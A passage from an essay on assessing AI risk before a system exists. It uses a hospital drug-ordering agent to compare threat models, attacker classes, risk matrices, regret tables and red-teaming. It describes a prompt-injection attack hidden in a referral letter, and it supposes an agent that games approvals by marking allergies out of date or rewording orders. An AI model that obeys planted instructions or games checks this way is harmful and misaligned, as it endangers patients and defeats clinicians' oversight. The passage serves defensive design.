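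von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, adapt the approach to AI in seven steps. The user names a key asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of patient data, then draws the architecture. A software tool extracts the assets from the drawing and searches published catalogues of attacks on AI for threats to them. The user decides which threats are relevant, chooses controls and, if necessary, estimates the remaining financial risk. If the drawing includes training data from an untrusted source, for example, the tool suggests data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that corrupt what the model learns.

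Only the first step is possible without any architecture, but teams can repeat the next few steps for each candidate design. The method also includes assets that a conventional list could easily omit. The hospital would probably remember its patient records and drug stocks, but it might forget the agent's standing instructions, the data the supplier used to train the agent, and the agent's permission to place orders, which a thief would probably value most.

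### Choosing a class of attacker

The hospital can decide how strong an attacker it wants to withstand without naming everyone who might attack it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, took this approach for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities, and anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. RAND defined five security levels, each designed to withstand one class of attacker, described by its resources. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same classes to the theft of the techniques behind the models.

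| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100, with state support | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
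| 5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as a tool for working out what security an organisation will need if it wants to protect a given asset against a given class of attacker. The answer depends on the attacker's chance of success, but not on the chance that such an attacker will appear. RAND asked experts to score, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), how likely one operation by each class would be to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. The experts agreed more about classes 1 to 3 than about states, and most said they were very uncertain about attacks specific to AI.

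Class 3 is a sensible choice for the hospital because it includes criminal gangs and the hospital's own staff. Planning only for class 1 would leave out insiders such as a pharmacist with a grievance. Even if it plans for a high class, the hospital shouldn't neglect basic security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts considered exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees to be feasible routes even for class 1, since they depend on the defender's mistakes. The classes may also need revising, because one person can now direct many AI agents, which makes the number of people a weaker guide to what an attacker can do.

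The developer of a frontier model can choose a class before training starts, when there are no weights to steal. It may have to choose this early, because secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might eventually need the top two levels to start planning now.

### Rating the difficulty of an attack

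ISO/SAE 21434 also offers a way to compare attacks without predicting who will attempt them. Car makers rate the feasibility of each attack, and attacks that take less effort get a higher rating. *Attack feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, explains that "attackers don't roll dice". Parts fail at random, but a motivated attacker acts as soon as they have the means.

In one approach, analysts add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the standard's example scale, in which up to a week's work scores 1 point, up to a month's 4, and up to six months' 17. An attack's feasibility is rated high if its total is 13 or less, medium if it is 14 to 19, low if it is 20 to 24, and very low if it is 25 or more.

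The hospital could use this scale. Planting a false instruction in a referral letter might take a week (1), some skill (3), only public knowledge (0), easy access (1) and a laptop (0), for a total of 5, which is high feasibility. Altering the pharmacy's records from outside might take six months (17), an expert (6), confidential knowledge (7), difficult access (10) and a laptop (0), for a total of 40, which is very low feasibility. Every number is a guess, but the hospital's programmers know more about these tasks than about the intentions of unknown attackers.

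The ratings are less objective than they look. Breier and Hou show that the same electromagnetic pulse attack on a car's electronics can receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether someone has published the method and whether the attacker owns the car. The standard's two other approaches give every attack that requires physical access a rating of very low, however weak the protection.

Ratings can also go out of date. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack that needs no confidential design data. It scores 3 points lower for time, 3 for expertise and 7 for inside knowledge than an attack that does need such data. The total falls from 21 to 8, so the feasibility rating for the same, unchanged vehicle rises from low to high.

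Breier and Hou propose that hardware analysts give a component no credit for its particular resistance to attack until they have the required evidence. The same rule would suit AI models. Under this rule, the hospital should assume that an untested model will follow any instruction it finds in a letter.

### When the AI is the problem

The term "threat agent" suggests a person outside the system or an employee within it. An AI agent doesn't fit either description neatly. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and can treat part of a document as an instruction. Someone could exploit this through prompt injection, for example by adding a line to a referral letter, perhaps in white type, stating that the patient's penicillin allergy has been disproved and that the agent should order penicillin. The writer never logs in to the hospital's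 systems, and the agent places the order with its own valid permissions, so software that only checks logins will raise no alarm.

RAND's list of attacks leaves out most prompt injection because it is less likely to contribute to the theft of model weights. This omission is reasonable when the concern is weight theft, but the hospital can't use the list unchanged.

Harm can also come from the agent's learned behaviour, even when there is no attacker and no part has failed. Suppose training has rewarded a model for completing tasks, and the agent learns that an order goes through if it first marks the patient's allergy as out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a milder case at AI companies, where an internal coding assistant with broad access might show employees material they have no permission to see. The security team may think such behaviour is a safety matter while the safety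 team thinks it is a security matter, so neither deals with it.

A good reason to start from losses is that the same remedy often works whatever the cause. If the agent has no permission to edit allergy records, neither a malicious letter nor a bad habit from training can make it edit them.

Intent does matter when the hospital decides how far to rely on a check. The earlier calculation was based on clinicians catching nine dangerous errors in ten. That rate might hold for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can keep rewording a dangerous order until it looks routine, and clinicians might then catch none. A model rewarded in training for getting approvals could learn to reword orders in the same way, without any attacker.

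Developers of a frontier model can treat the model as a possible insider and ask what it could reach during training, such as its own code, its test results or the internet. They can't confidently assign it to one of RAND's attacker classes, because they don't yet know how skilled it will be or how many copies will run at once.

### Comparing two hospital designs

The hospital can now compare designs by assuming that an attacker controls one part and working out what the attacker gains. In the direct design, an agent reads the whole patient record and sends orders to the pharmacy. In the approval design, the same agent can only draft orders. A clinician reviews each draft in an approval program, which sends approved orders to the pharmacy. The table covers the case where the agent follows any instruction planted in a document.

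| What the attacker controls | Gain in the direct design | Gain in the approval design |
|---|---|---|
| One document that the agent reads | Dangerous active orders, for any patient the agent can order for | Dangerous drafts, which a clinician must still approve |
| The agent | Dangerous active orders on every ward, and all the records | Dangerous drafts on every ward, and all the records |
| One clinician's login | Any order that the clinician may place | The same, including approval of the agent's drafts |
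| The approval program | Does not apply | Dangerous active orders on every ward |

In the direct design, a letter from a stranger is enough to put a patient's life at risk. In the approval design, the attacker also needs a clinician to make a mistake. However, the approval program is a new target, and an attacker who controls it has as much power over orders as one who controls the agent in the direct design. The hospital can reduce this risk by having each clinician sign orders with a personal digital key and having the pharmacy check the signatures. The program then can't forge an approval, though it could still show clinicians false information. The two designs are equally bad for privacy because the agent reads every record in both. Restricting what the agent can read would help.

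The clinician's check also has to be independent of the agent. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary of the patient, one malicious letter can make the agent both propose a dangerous order and present false evidence for it. Two leaves joined by AND in the attack tree then become one, because a single step achieves both. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness if both read the letter. The screen should take allergies and test results directly from the record.

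The approval design is worse in one respect, because an attacker who controls the agent could flood clinicians with drafts and delay the urgent ones. Limiting the number of drafts and routing urgent orders separately would help. With these changes and the personal keys, an attacker gains less from a planted document or a compromised agent under the approval design, and the hospital can conclude this without estimating any probability. The hospital still has to decide whether the protection justifies the delay and the staff time.

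### Endless worst cases and unlikely attackers

One objection to this kind of analysis is that it never ends. A team that assumes the attacker has every password and unlimited skill can always imagine another disaster. The attacker might also control several parts of the system at once, which adds many more cases. A system with ten parts has ten cases in which the attacker controls one part, 45 in which they control two, and 1,023 counting every combination.

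The usual response is to limit the analysis in advance. The hospital can examine each part individually, then only the pairs that could lead to a death. Freeman and colleagues describe CCE as triage. They keep only events above a severity threshold and tell teams to concentrate on the most plausible attacks. This works, but teams must judge likelihood later, when they decide which attacks are plausible. Postponing that judgment still helps because the team has already recorded the worst events and can't overlook one merely because an attack seemed improbable.

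The other objection is that worst-case thinking wastes money on attackers who will never come. Kamal and colleagues give the example of a company that would have to spend $20,000 to remove every potential security bug, when it could lose $2,000 in a data loss. A hospital that prepared for RAND's class 5 would make the same mistake on a far larger scale. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the first two levels of protection impose little burden, while the top two are likely to change how an organisation operates, with isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel.

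RAND's levels partly address this objection, since an organisation can choose a lower level, or different levels for different assets. Freeman and colleagues also call for a cost-benefit analysis before any change. Some of the best protections, such as removing a permission at the concept stage, cost little and also prevent accidents. The objection is stronger against expensive defences that are useful only against a rare attacker. For those, the hospital's managers have to judge who might want to attack the hospital, and they should record their judgment and reasons.

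### Evidence that threat modelling works

Good evidence that threat modelling prevents attacks is hard to get. Many attacks remain secret. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually go undetected for years, so a short list of known breaches doesn't prove that a system is secure. Teams that do threat modelling are probably also more careful in other ways, so it is difficult to tell what caused a good result. Le's review of 151 works, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), cites the view that security research has enough techniques but lacks clarity about what would count as evidence.

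Von der Assen and colleagues tested their method with users. Security and data science experts made a threat model for a platform that trains AI on clinical data, and participants then tried to recreate it with the tool. The researchers report that the tool helped participants do this and that they found it easy to use. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the experts' model was complete or correct. The trial therefore measured agreement with experts, but it couldn't show whether the platform would suffer fewer attacks.

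Studies of past attacks provide some indirect support. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components and found that seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update feature, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation. Tänzer cites an older estimate that proper use of cryptography could have prevented fewer than 15 per cent of the security advisories from computer emergency teams. Both findings are reasons to examine the whole design for easy ways in, but they don't show that teams will find them.

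When STPA-Sec was new, its developers had promising case studies and planned a formal comparison with red teams that used attack trees. A more direct test would be to give several teams the same concept, have only half of them do threat modelling, and then have the same attackers target all the prototypes.

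## Ranking risks without probabilities

The hospital now has a list of hazards and a list of attacks, and it can't give every entry equal attention. It can compare attacks by the effort each one takes, but it has no such scale for accidents. Most teams would use a risk matrix for these, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. The team puts each hazard in a cell and works on the highest ratings first. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people recommend matrices most strongly when they have little or no data.

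To fill in a risk matrix, the hospital would have to invent likelihoods. Suppose it guesses that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of the agent's orders will contain a dangerous error. On a scale adapted from Britain's National Health Service, where each frequency band covers a factor of ten, that range touches three bands, from "very low" to "medium". Whoever fills in the matrix can defend any of the three, and the choice may determine whether anyone works on the hazard. Someone reading the matrix a year later can't tell whether the rating came from a guess or a measurement.

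### How a matrix reverses two risks

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a matrix can mislead even when the likelihoods are right. Suppose the hospital calls an event frequent if it happens more than ten times a year, and serious if it adds more than ten days to a patient's stay. The matrix rates an event low if it is neither, medium if it is only one, and high if it is both.

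| Event | Times a year | Extra days each time | Extra days a year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated painkiller order | 8 | 7 | 56 | Low |
| Wrong dose of a blood thinner | 1 | 14 | 14 | Medium |

The hospital would deal with the blood thinner first, although the painkiller costs four times as many days.

In both rows, the frequency and the extra days add up to 15. Cox used a line like this to represent the common situation in which worse events are rarer. Every event on this line with a medium rating adds fewer than 50 days a year, and every event with a low rating adds at least 50. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of one medium and one low event in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. He also calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction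 of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than a tenth.

Redrawing the cells doesn't solve the problem. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the project-management blog Eight to Late, explains that points of equal risk lie on a curve, which always cuts across cells because their edges are straight. Cox proved from three modest consistency rules that a three-by-three matrix with three colours has only one acceptable colouring. Few hospitals would accept it, because it makes everything in the lowest band of likelihood green, however many people it might kill.

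It is less clear how often the reversals happen in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The worse infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put them in a sensible order. Reversals appeared only when the researchers generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. However, the "low" rating covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. The researchers recommend using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

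Their ranking also depends on how severe they judge each virus to be, and no redesign of the matrix would fix that. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, and the Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100 and a frequency of nine in ten. Multiplying gives 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein-Barr, so the milder virus scores 900 times as high. These figures treat HIV as a thousand times as severe as Epstein-Barr. Someone who thought it was a million times as severe would get 100 for HIV, slightly more than the 90 for Epstein-Barr.

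Cox argues against crude categories by comparing them with the true numbers. His argument isn't a reason to avoid good numbers when a team has them, but the hospital doesn't have them yet.

### Ranking by severity and authority

The hospital can say how bad each outcome would be and how much the software could do to cause it without anyone intervening. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, ranks software by these two factors. According to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data.

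The standard dates from 2012, and its current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Most of the changes that Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* concern harm to civilians in military operations, and none are to the software tables. The working group was planning to draft a successor, MIL-STD-882F.

The standard has four severity categories. Catastrophic outcomes include death, permanent total disability and losses of $10 million or more. Critical outcomes include permanent partial disability and injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. A marginal injury causes the loss of at least one working day, and a negligible one causes no lost days. The rows of the next table are the standard's five categories of software control, and the cells give a criticality index, in which 1 means the most work is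 required.

| What the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it acts, and nobody can be sure of stepping in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete its commands, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
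| 4. Influential: it informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software's safety in depth. It can skip the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. At index 4 it must do only safety testing, and at index 5 it doesn't have to do any of this work.

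A team that skips the required work must record the software's contribution to risk as high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. This rule is sensible for an unfinished design because a gap in knowledge counts against the design until someone fills it, whereas an ordinary matrix leaves room for an optimistic guess.

Smith (2012) explains in *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of slides on the software process, that a team takes a hazard it has already identified and works out how much control the software has over it. The hospital can do this for an active order for a lethal dose, comparing three designs. Two are the direct and approval designs from the security analysis. The third is an advice-only design, in which clinicians write every order and the agent comments on drug interactions.

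| Design | Control category | Index for a lethal dose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1, or 2 if an independent check has time to stop an order | 1 |
| Approval | 3 if several independent safeguards cover the hazard, otherwise 2 | 2, otherwise 1 |
| Advice only | 3 if clinicians rely on the comments and independent safeguards remain, 4 if they check interactions themselves as they do now | 2 or 3 |

The approval design gets a better index than the direct design only if the clinician's check is independent of the agent. Otherwise, both get the same index. In the advice-only design, the agent can gain influence without any change to its permissions. If clinicians stop looking up interactions because the agent usually mentions them, its omissions become dangerous.

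Index 1 is a particular problem for AI. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam point out that methods for analysing ordinary code don't work on a trained model. A team would probably be unable to complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function. Nagy and Sivapragasam advise reducing the software's authority instead, and recommend aiming for category 3 whenever a function provides safety-critical information or controls something that could kill. By this reasoning, the hospital would currently have to record the direct design as a high risk, however diligent its programmers were.

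The standard also ranks safeguards without using probabilities. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design change that reduces it, then engineered protections, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, teams should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An instruction for clinicians to read drafts carefully falls into that category. Software that rejects any order above a drug's maximum dose is an engineered protection.

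However, the software table determines how much work a team must do and, according to the standard, does not measure risk. For overall risk, the standard uses a conventional matrix and allows verbal likelihoods such as "remote" where data are missing. The table also leaves out the harm that software could prevent if it had more authority. A patient with sepsis may be safer with an agent that can order antibiotics at once than with one that drafts the order and waits for a busy doctor to approve it. The hospital therefore has to apply the table to a failure to order antibiotics as well as to a dangerous order. If the two results conflict, it has to compare the designs by some other method.

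### Using bounds

A team that can't estimate a number can sometimes give its lowest and highest possible values. The team then carries both values through the calculation instead of a single guess in the middle. Probability bounds analysis is a more developed form of this method.

The earlier formula for the number of dangerous orders that get through in a year was 730,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the agent's rate of dangerous errors and *c* is the share that clinicians catch. For the direct design, *c* is zero, and the hospital's range for *e* gives between 7 and 730 dangerous orders a year. For the approval design, suppose the hospital can say only that clinicians would catch between 0 and 95 per cent of the errors. The range is then from less than 1 to 730.

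The hospital can rank the designs on this hazard without knowing *e*, even though these ranges overlap almost completely. Both designs use the same agent, so *e* is the same in both. The approval design lets through (1 − *c*) times as many dangerous orders as the direct one, so it can't let through more unless clinicians add errors of their own.

Bounds are also useful for checking claims about layers of protection. Suppose a clinician and a second model each miss one dangerous draft in ten. A salesperson might multiply these rates and claim that only one dangerous draft in a hundred will pass both, which is correct if the misses are independent. But if the second model misses exactly the drafts that the clinician misses, one in ten will pass. Without evidence of how the misses overlap, the hospital can only say that the share passing both is between zero and one in ten.

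The hospital can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose its files show that clinicians working without an agent let through 100 dangerous orders a year. The direct design would do better only if *e* were below 1 in 7,300. The approval design, with clinicians catching nine errors in ten, would do better if *e* were below 1 in 730. The hospital can calculate these thresholds without estimating *e*, and they show how accurate a test would need to be.

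A range can be as unfounded as a single number. There is no evidence for the hospital's lower figure of 1 in 100,000, and using it as the end of a range doesn't change that. A team with no reason to set narrower limits can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

### Choosing the smallest worst regret

Some decisions depend on facts that no bound can settle. In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed making such decisions by comparing regret. A design's regret is the difference between its result and that of the best design the team could have chosen had it known the facts. The team works out each design's largest regret and picks the design whose largest regret is smallest.

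For the hospital, the result is the number of dangerous orders plus dangerously late ones in a year. An accurate model makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 100,000 orders, and an error-prone model in 1 of every 1,000. Careful clinicians catch nine of every ten errors. Waiting for approval makes 40 orders dangerously late. Under the advice-only design, clinicians produce 100 dangerous orders and 50 dangerously late ones, as they do now. Regrets are in brackets.

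| Design | Accurate model, careful clinicians | Error-prone model, careful clinicians | Error-prone model, clinicians approve unread | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 (0) | 730 (617) | 730 (580) | 617 |
| Approval | 41 (34) | 113 (0) | 770 (620) | 620 |
| Advice only | 150 (143) | 150 (37) | 150 (0) | 143 |

The advice-only design has the smallest worst regret, even though it is never better than the approval design when clinicians are careful and the model is accurate. If the hospital had left out the case in which clinicians approve drafts unread, the approval design would have had the smallest worst regret, at 34. The choice therefore depends on which cases the team includes, and a team that wants a particular answer can get it by leaving out a case that counts against it.

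The table shows that the share of dangerous drafts clinicians catch matters most. With an error-prone model, the approval design has the smaller worst regret as long as they catch at least about 65 per cent. The hospital can measure this share before it chooses a model by planting errors among the drafts clinicians review at the end of a long shift.

Removing an option that nobody would choose can also change which of the others wins, because regret depends on the best option available in each case. Suppose clinicians on their worst days catch 68 per cent. The approval design wins when all three designs are compared, but the advice-only design wins if the hospital first removes the direct design. A careful team will therefore repeat the calculation with and without its weakest candidates. With this method, the hospital doesn't have to guess how likely each case is, but it still has to estimate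 how each design would perform and decide whether a late order is as bad as a dangerous one.

### Preferring choices that can be undone

A wrong choice does less harm if the hospital can switch designs later. Suppose it could discover how accurate the model is and switch within three months. Starting with advice only would add about 36 bad orders (a quarter of 143) if the model proved accurate, while starting with the direct design would add about 154 (a quarter of 617) if it proved error-prone. The hospital can still learn how accurate the model is after a cautious start, because the agent can write its own orders in the background for pharmacists to compare with the clinicians' real ones.

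The hospital can rank designs by how easily they could be reversed. For each design, it can ask how long it would take to withdraw the agent's permission, who could do so at night, whether staff could still order by the old route, and what would alert staff that the permission needed to be withdrawn. It can check the answers by switching the agent off for a day.

A reversible design can still cause irreversible harm, since withdrawing a permission doesn't help a patient who has already received a lethal dose. Keeping the old ordering system as a fallback also requires maintenance and staff practice, and using two systems at once can produce conflicting records of what a patient is taking. Reversibility is most useful for choosing between designs whose possible losses are similar.

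The difference can be much greater for the developer of a frontier model. A developer can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers, but can't recall copies of weights it has published. It can also wait to grant internet access until a model has passed its tests, but can't undo what a model did online during training.

### How many trials a number needs

Once there is a working agent, the hospital can replace some of its guesses with counts. Suppose it wants evidence that the agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 order in 10,000. It runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be

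(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The hospital wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent when *p* is 1 in 10,000. That requires *n* to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999), which is 29,956, or about 30,000. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the failure rate to get the number of failure-free trials.

Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the agent's failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a run of 30,000 trials without a failure would happen at most one time in twenty. One failure during the run would raise the number of trials required to about 47,000.

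The agent can process 30,000 orders in fifteen days, but a pharmacist would need 500 hours to judge them all at a minute each. Even if the agent met the target of 1 in 10,000, at 2,000 orders a day it could still produce one dangerous order every five days, or 73 a year. To support a claim of fewer than one a year, the hospital would need about 2.2 million failure-free trials, which is three years of orders.

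The trials must also resemble the orders the agent will handle. If one trial in ten involves a patient with a penicillin allergy, the clean run contains 3,000 such patients, which supports only the claim that the failure rate for that group is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation does not measure the risk from attackers, who choose the inputs most likely to make the agent fail.

A change of architecture can invalidate the trial results. If the hospital replaces the model, gives it the full patient record instead of the medication list, or adds a tool, the agent may get different orders wrong. After a small change, the hospital may have good reasons to think the old result still holds, but it has to justify that separately, because the 30,000 trials tested only the old design. Large test campaigns therefore make little sense while designs are still changing, and early decisions have to depend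 on the other methods.

### The case for estimating anyway

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that AI developers should still estimate probabilities. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how likely a reactor core is to suffer damage. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to damage and combine the likelihoods of the steps. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme.

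Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the traditional version doesn't fit AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody put on the diagram. Their version therefore uses coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, where data are scarce.

Assessors go through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. They imagine each entry at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from mistakes and harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm, use reference examples to choose bands for likelihood and severity, and record the evidence and assumptions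 at every step. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Their best argument is that writing down a probability lets other people dispute the assumptions behind it. A hospital that chooses the direct design has in effect judged that *e* is low enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. If somebody writes "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, because a similar model made four such errors in 9,000 test orders", a pharmacist can object that the test left out children, which nobody could do if a manager had kept the judgment private. The same is true of the regret table, which contains many numbers and is useful partly because anyone can dispute them.

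Wisakanto and colleagues would also rather have a mediocre answer to the right question than an excellent answer to the wrong one. A developer that reports only what it can measure precisely may leave out the worst outcomes, because those are usually the hardest to measure.

But coarse bands bring back some of the problems Cox identified. If each likelihood band and each severity band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same pair of bands can differ by a factor of a hundred. Combining many such estimates into one report card can also make the overall result look better supported than any of the individual estimates.

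### Asking experts

Where there are no data, estimates have to come from experts, and there are established methods for collecting them. In Roger Cooke's method, each expert gives a range for every unknown quantity, typically with a 5 per cent chance that the true value lies below it and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above. The experts also answer calibration questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. Experts whose ranges on these questions are both reliable and narrow get more weight in the final estimate. In other methods, the experts explain their reasons to one another and then estimate again in private, so that they don't simply defer to a senior colleague.

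The hospital could ask its pharmacists questions whose answers it can look up, such as what share of last year's opioid orders the pharmacy queried. If a pharmacist gives 90 per cent ranges for twenty such questions, about eighteen should contain the true answer. If only ten do, the ranges are too narrow, and the hospital should widen that pharmacist's estimates about the agent or give them less weight.

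Calibration questions test whether people know the limits of their knowledge on subjects where the answers are known. Pharmacists who are well calibrated about human prescribing errors may still be wrong about a language model's errors, which could follow a different pattern. Experts have a poor forecasting record in some fields where outcomes depend on many people's decisions, such as politics and armed conflict. Some forecasts of AI capability have been checked. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but models from two companies did so in July 2025. Estimates of rare and severe harms are much harder to check, because it takes a very long time to tell whether an event happens once in a hundred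 years or once in a thousand.

Elicitation at the concept stage may be most useful for finding disagreements, which averaging the estimates would hide. If one pharmacist puts the agent's error rate a hundred times higher than another does, their reasons will probably point to something the hospital can test.

### Khlaaf's objection

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) calls determining the failure probabilities of AI systems an open problem. Hardware fails partly at random, as when radiation damages a component, so engineers can count failures and calculate a rate. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise, until someone changes the design. Engineers therefore build ordinary safety-critical software with increasingly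 rigorous methods, assuming that its design determines its behaviour.

That assumption does not hold for a learned system. Khlaaf writes that the design of a model "determines only how it learns, not what it learns". Khlaaf recommends basing AI assessments on MIL-STD-882E and defining the conditions in which a system should work before assessing its risks. Without such conditions, a failure rate has no clear meaning. The hospital can state a rate per order on adult wards, but for a model that people use for everything from poetry to chemistry, it is unclear what the rate would measure.

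Khlaaf's own framework still uses likelihoods, since it multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. In an illustrative entry, Khlaaf rates a language model's biased output as "occasional", with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but leaves working out such figures to future research.

Khlaaf and Wisakanto and colleagues both reject failure rates borrowed from hardware, and both want assessors to consider likelihood. They disagree about whether assessors should commit to numerical bands before anyone has shown that the bands are accurate. Khlaaf's objection to the bands is strongest for a model that nobody has trained, because the developer may have forecasts from smaller models but has nothing to run trials on. The objection is weaker for a finished agent doing one job, because the hospital can estimate the agent's error rate by counting its errors, without understanding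 what the model has learned. That estimate will be valid only for that agent and that job.

### When to use a number

The hospital can make it a rule to use a number for choosing between designs only if the number comes from a count on the same design in the same use, or if every value in its justified range would lead to the same choice. The hospital may use other numbers to decide what to investigate next, but must not use them to dismiss a hazard that could kill.

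For the rule to work, every number needs a label that stays with it when people copy it into a slide or a summary.

| Label | Where the number comes from | What it may be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Trials or records of this design in this use | Choosing or rejecting a design, until the design or its use changes |
| Bounded | Limits that follow from stated facts | Ruling out a design that is worse than another throughout the range |
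| Judged | Ranges from named experts, with their reasons and the date | Deciding what to test first |
| Assumed | A figure chosen to work an example or find a threshold | Showing which facts would change the decision |

A measured number also needs its conditions, as in "Fewer than 1 dangerous draft in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence, from 30,000 failure-free trials on adult wards; void if the model, its tools or the records it reads change." The figure of nine errors in ten caught by clinicians should stay labelled "assumed" until the hospital has planted errors and counted how many the clinicians find.

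## Red-teaming plans, prototypes and partly trained models

The hospital needs a screen to show its clinicians before it can count how many planted errors they catch. Red-teaming can start earlier, on the written plan, and continue with mock-ups and prototypes. The developer of a frontier model can test smaller models before it trains the large one, and then test checkpoints, which are copies of the large model saved partway through training. All of these differ from the finished system, so a red team has to ask whether each finding will still hold for it.

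### The purpose and the plan

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI companies have narrowed red-teaming to attacks on models they have already built. The practice began as a way to challenge plans. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

At inception, Majumdar and colleagues want the red team to ask whether the problem needs AI at all, why people want the project, what new problems it could create, and how an adversary might exploit it. The team should also imagine a system that works technically but still fails.

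The answer to the first question could end the hospital's project. Suppose its files show that most dangerous orders come from out-of-date allergy records. An agent that reads the same records will repeat the mistakes, and correcting the records might prevent more harm than the agent would, for less money.

Majumdar and colleagues also recommend a pre-mortem before development begins. In a pre-mortem, people assume the project has already failed and explain why. A hospital pharmacist might say that the agent sent orders faster than the pharmacy could prepare them, so urgent medicines waited behind routine ones. Each order would have been correct, so a red team that only attacked the model would have missed the problem.

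Once there is a proposed design, the red team can ask more specific questions, such as how its parts could interact unexpectedly, how someone could corrupt the data passing between them, and whether users will game the system or rely on it too much. It also asks whether the people overseeing the system would be able to do so. In the hospital's approval design, approving a draft might take one click while rejecting it requires a written reason. Busy clinicians would then have an incentive to approve doubtful drafts, whichever model wrote them.

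Faults like these carry over to every design that keeps the same feature, but some are only predictions about behaviour. Clinicians might write the reasons without complaint, and nobody can tell from the plan whether they will. The framework is a proposal based on experience in cybersecurity. It provides useful questions but only weak evidence that asking them prevents accidents.

### A person in the AI's place

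The hospital can test its prediction about clinicians before it has working software. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person stands in for the software. Here, a pharmacist in another room types drafts for invented patients, and clinicians review them on a copy of the approval screen.

The red team writes the pharmacist's script. It can include a lethal dose among fifty routine drafts, a false statement that someone has repeated a blood test, or a rush of drafts when the shift changes. The hospital then learns whether clinicians notice the dose, whether they check the statement against the record, and how they handle the rush.

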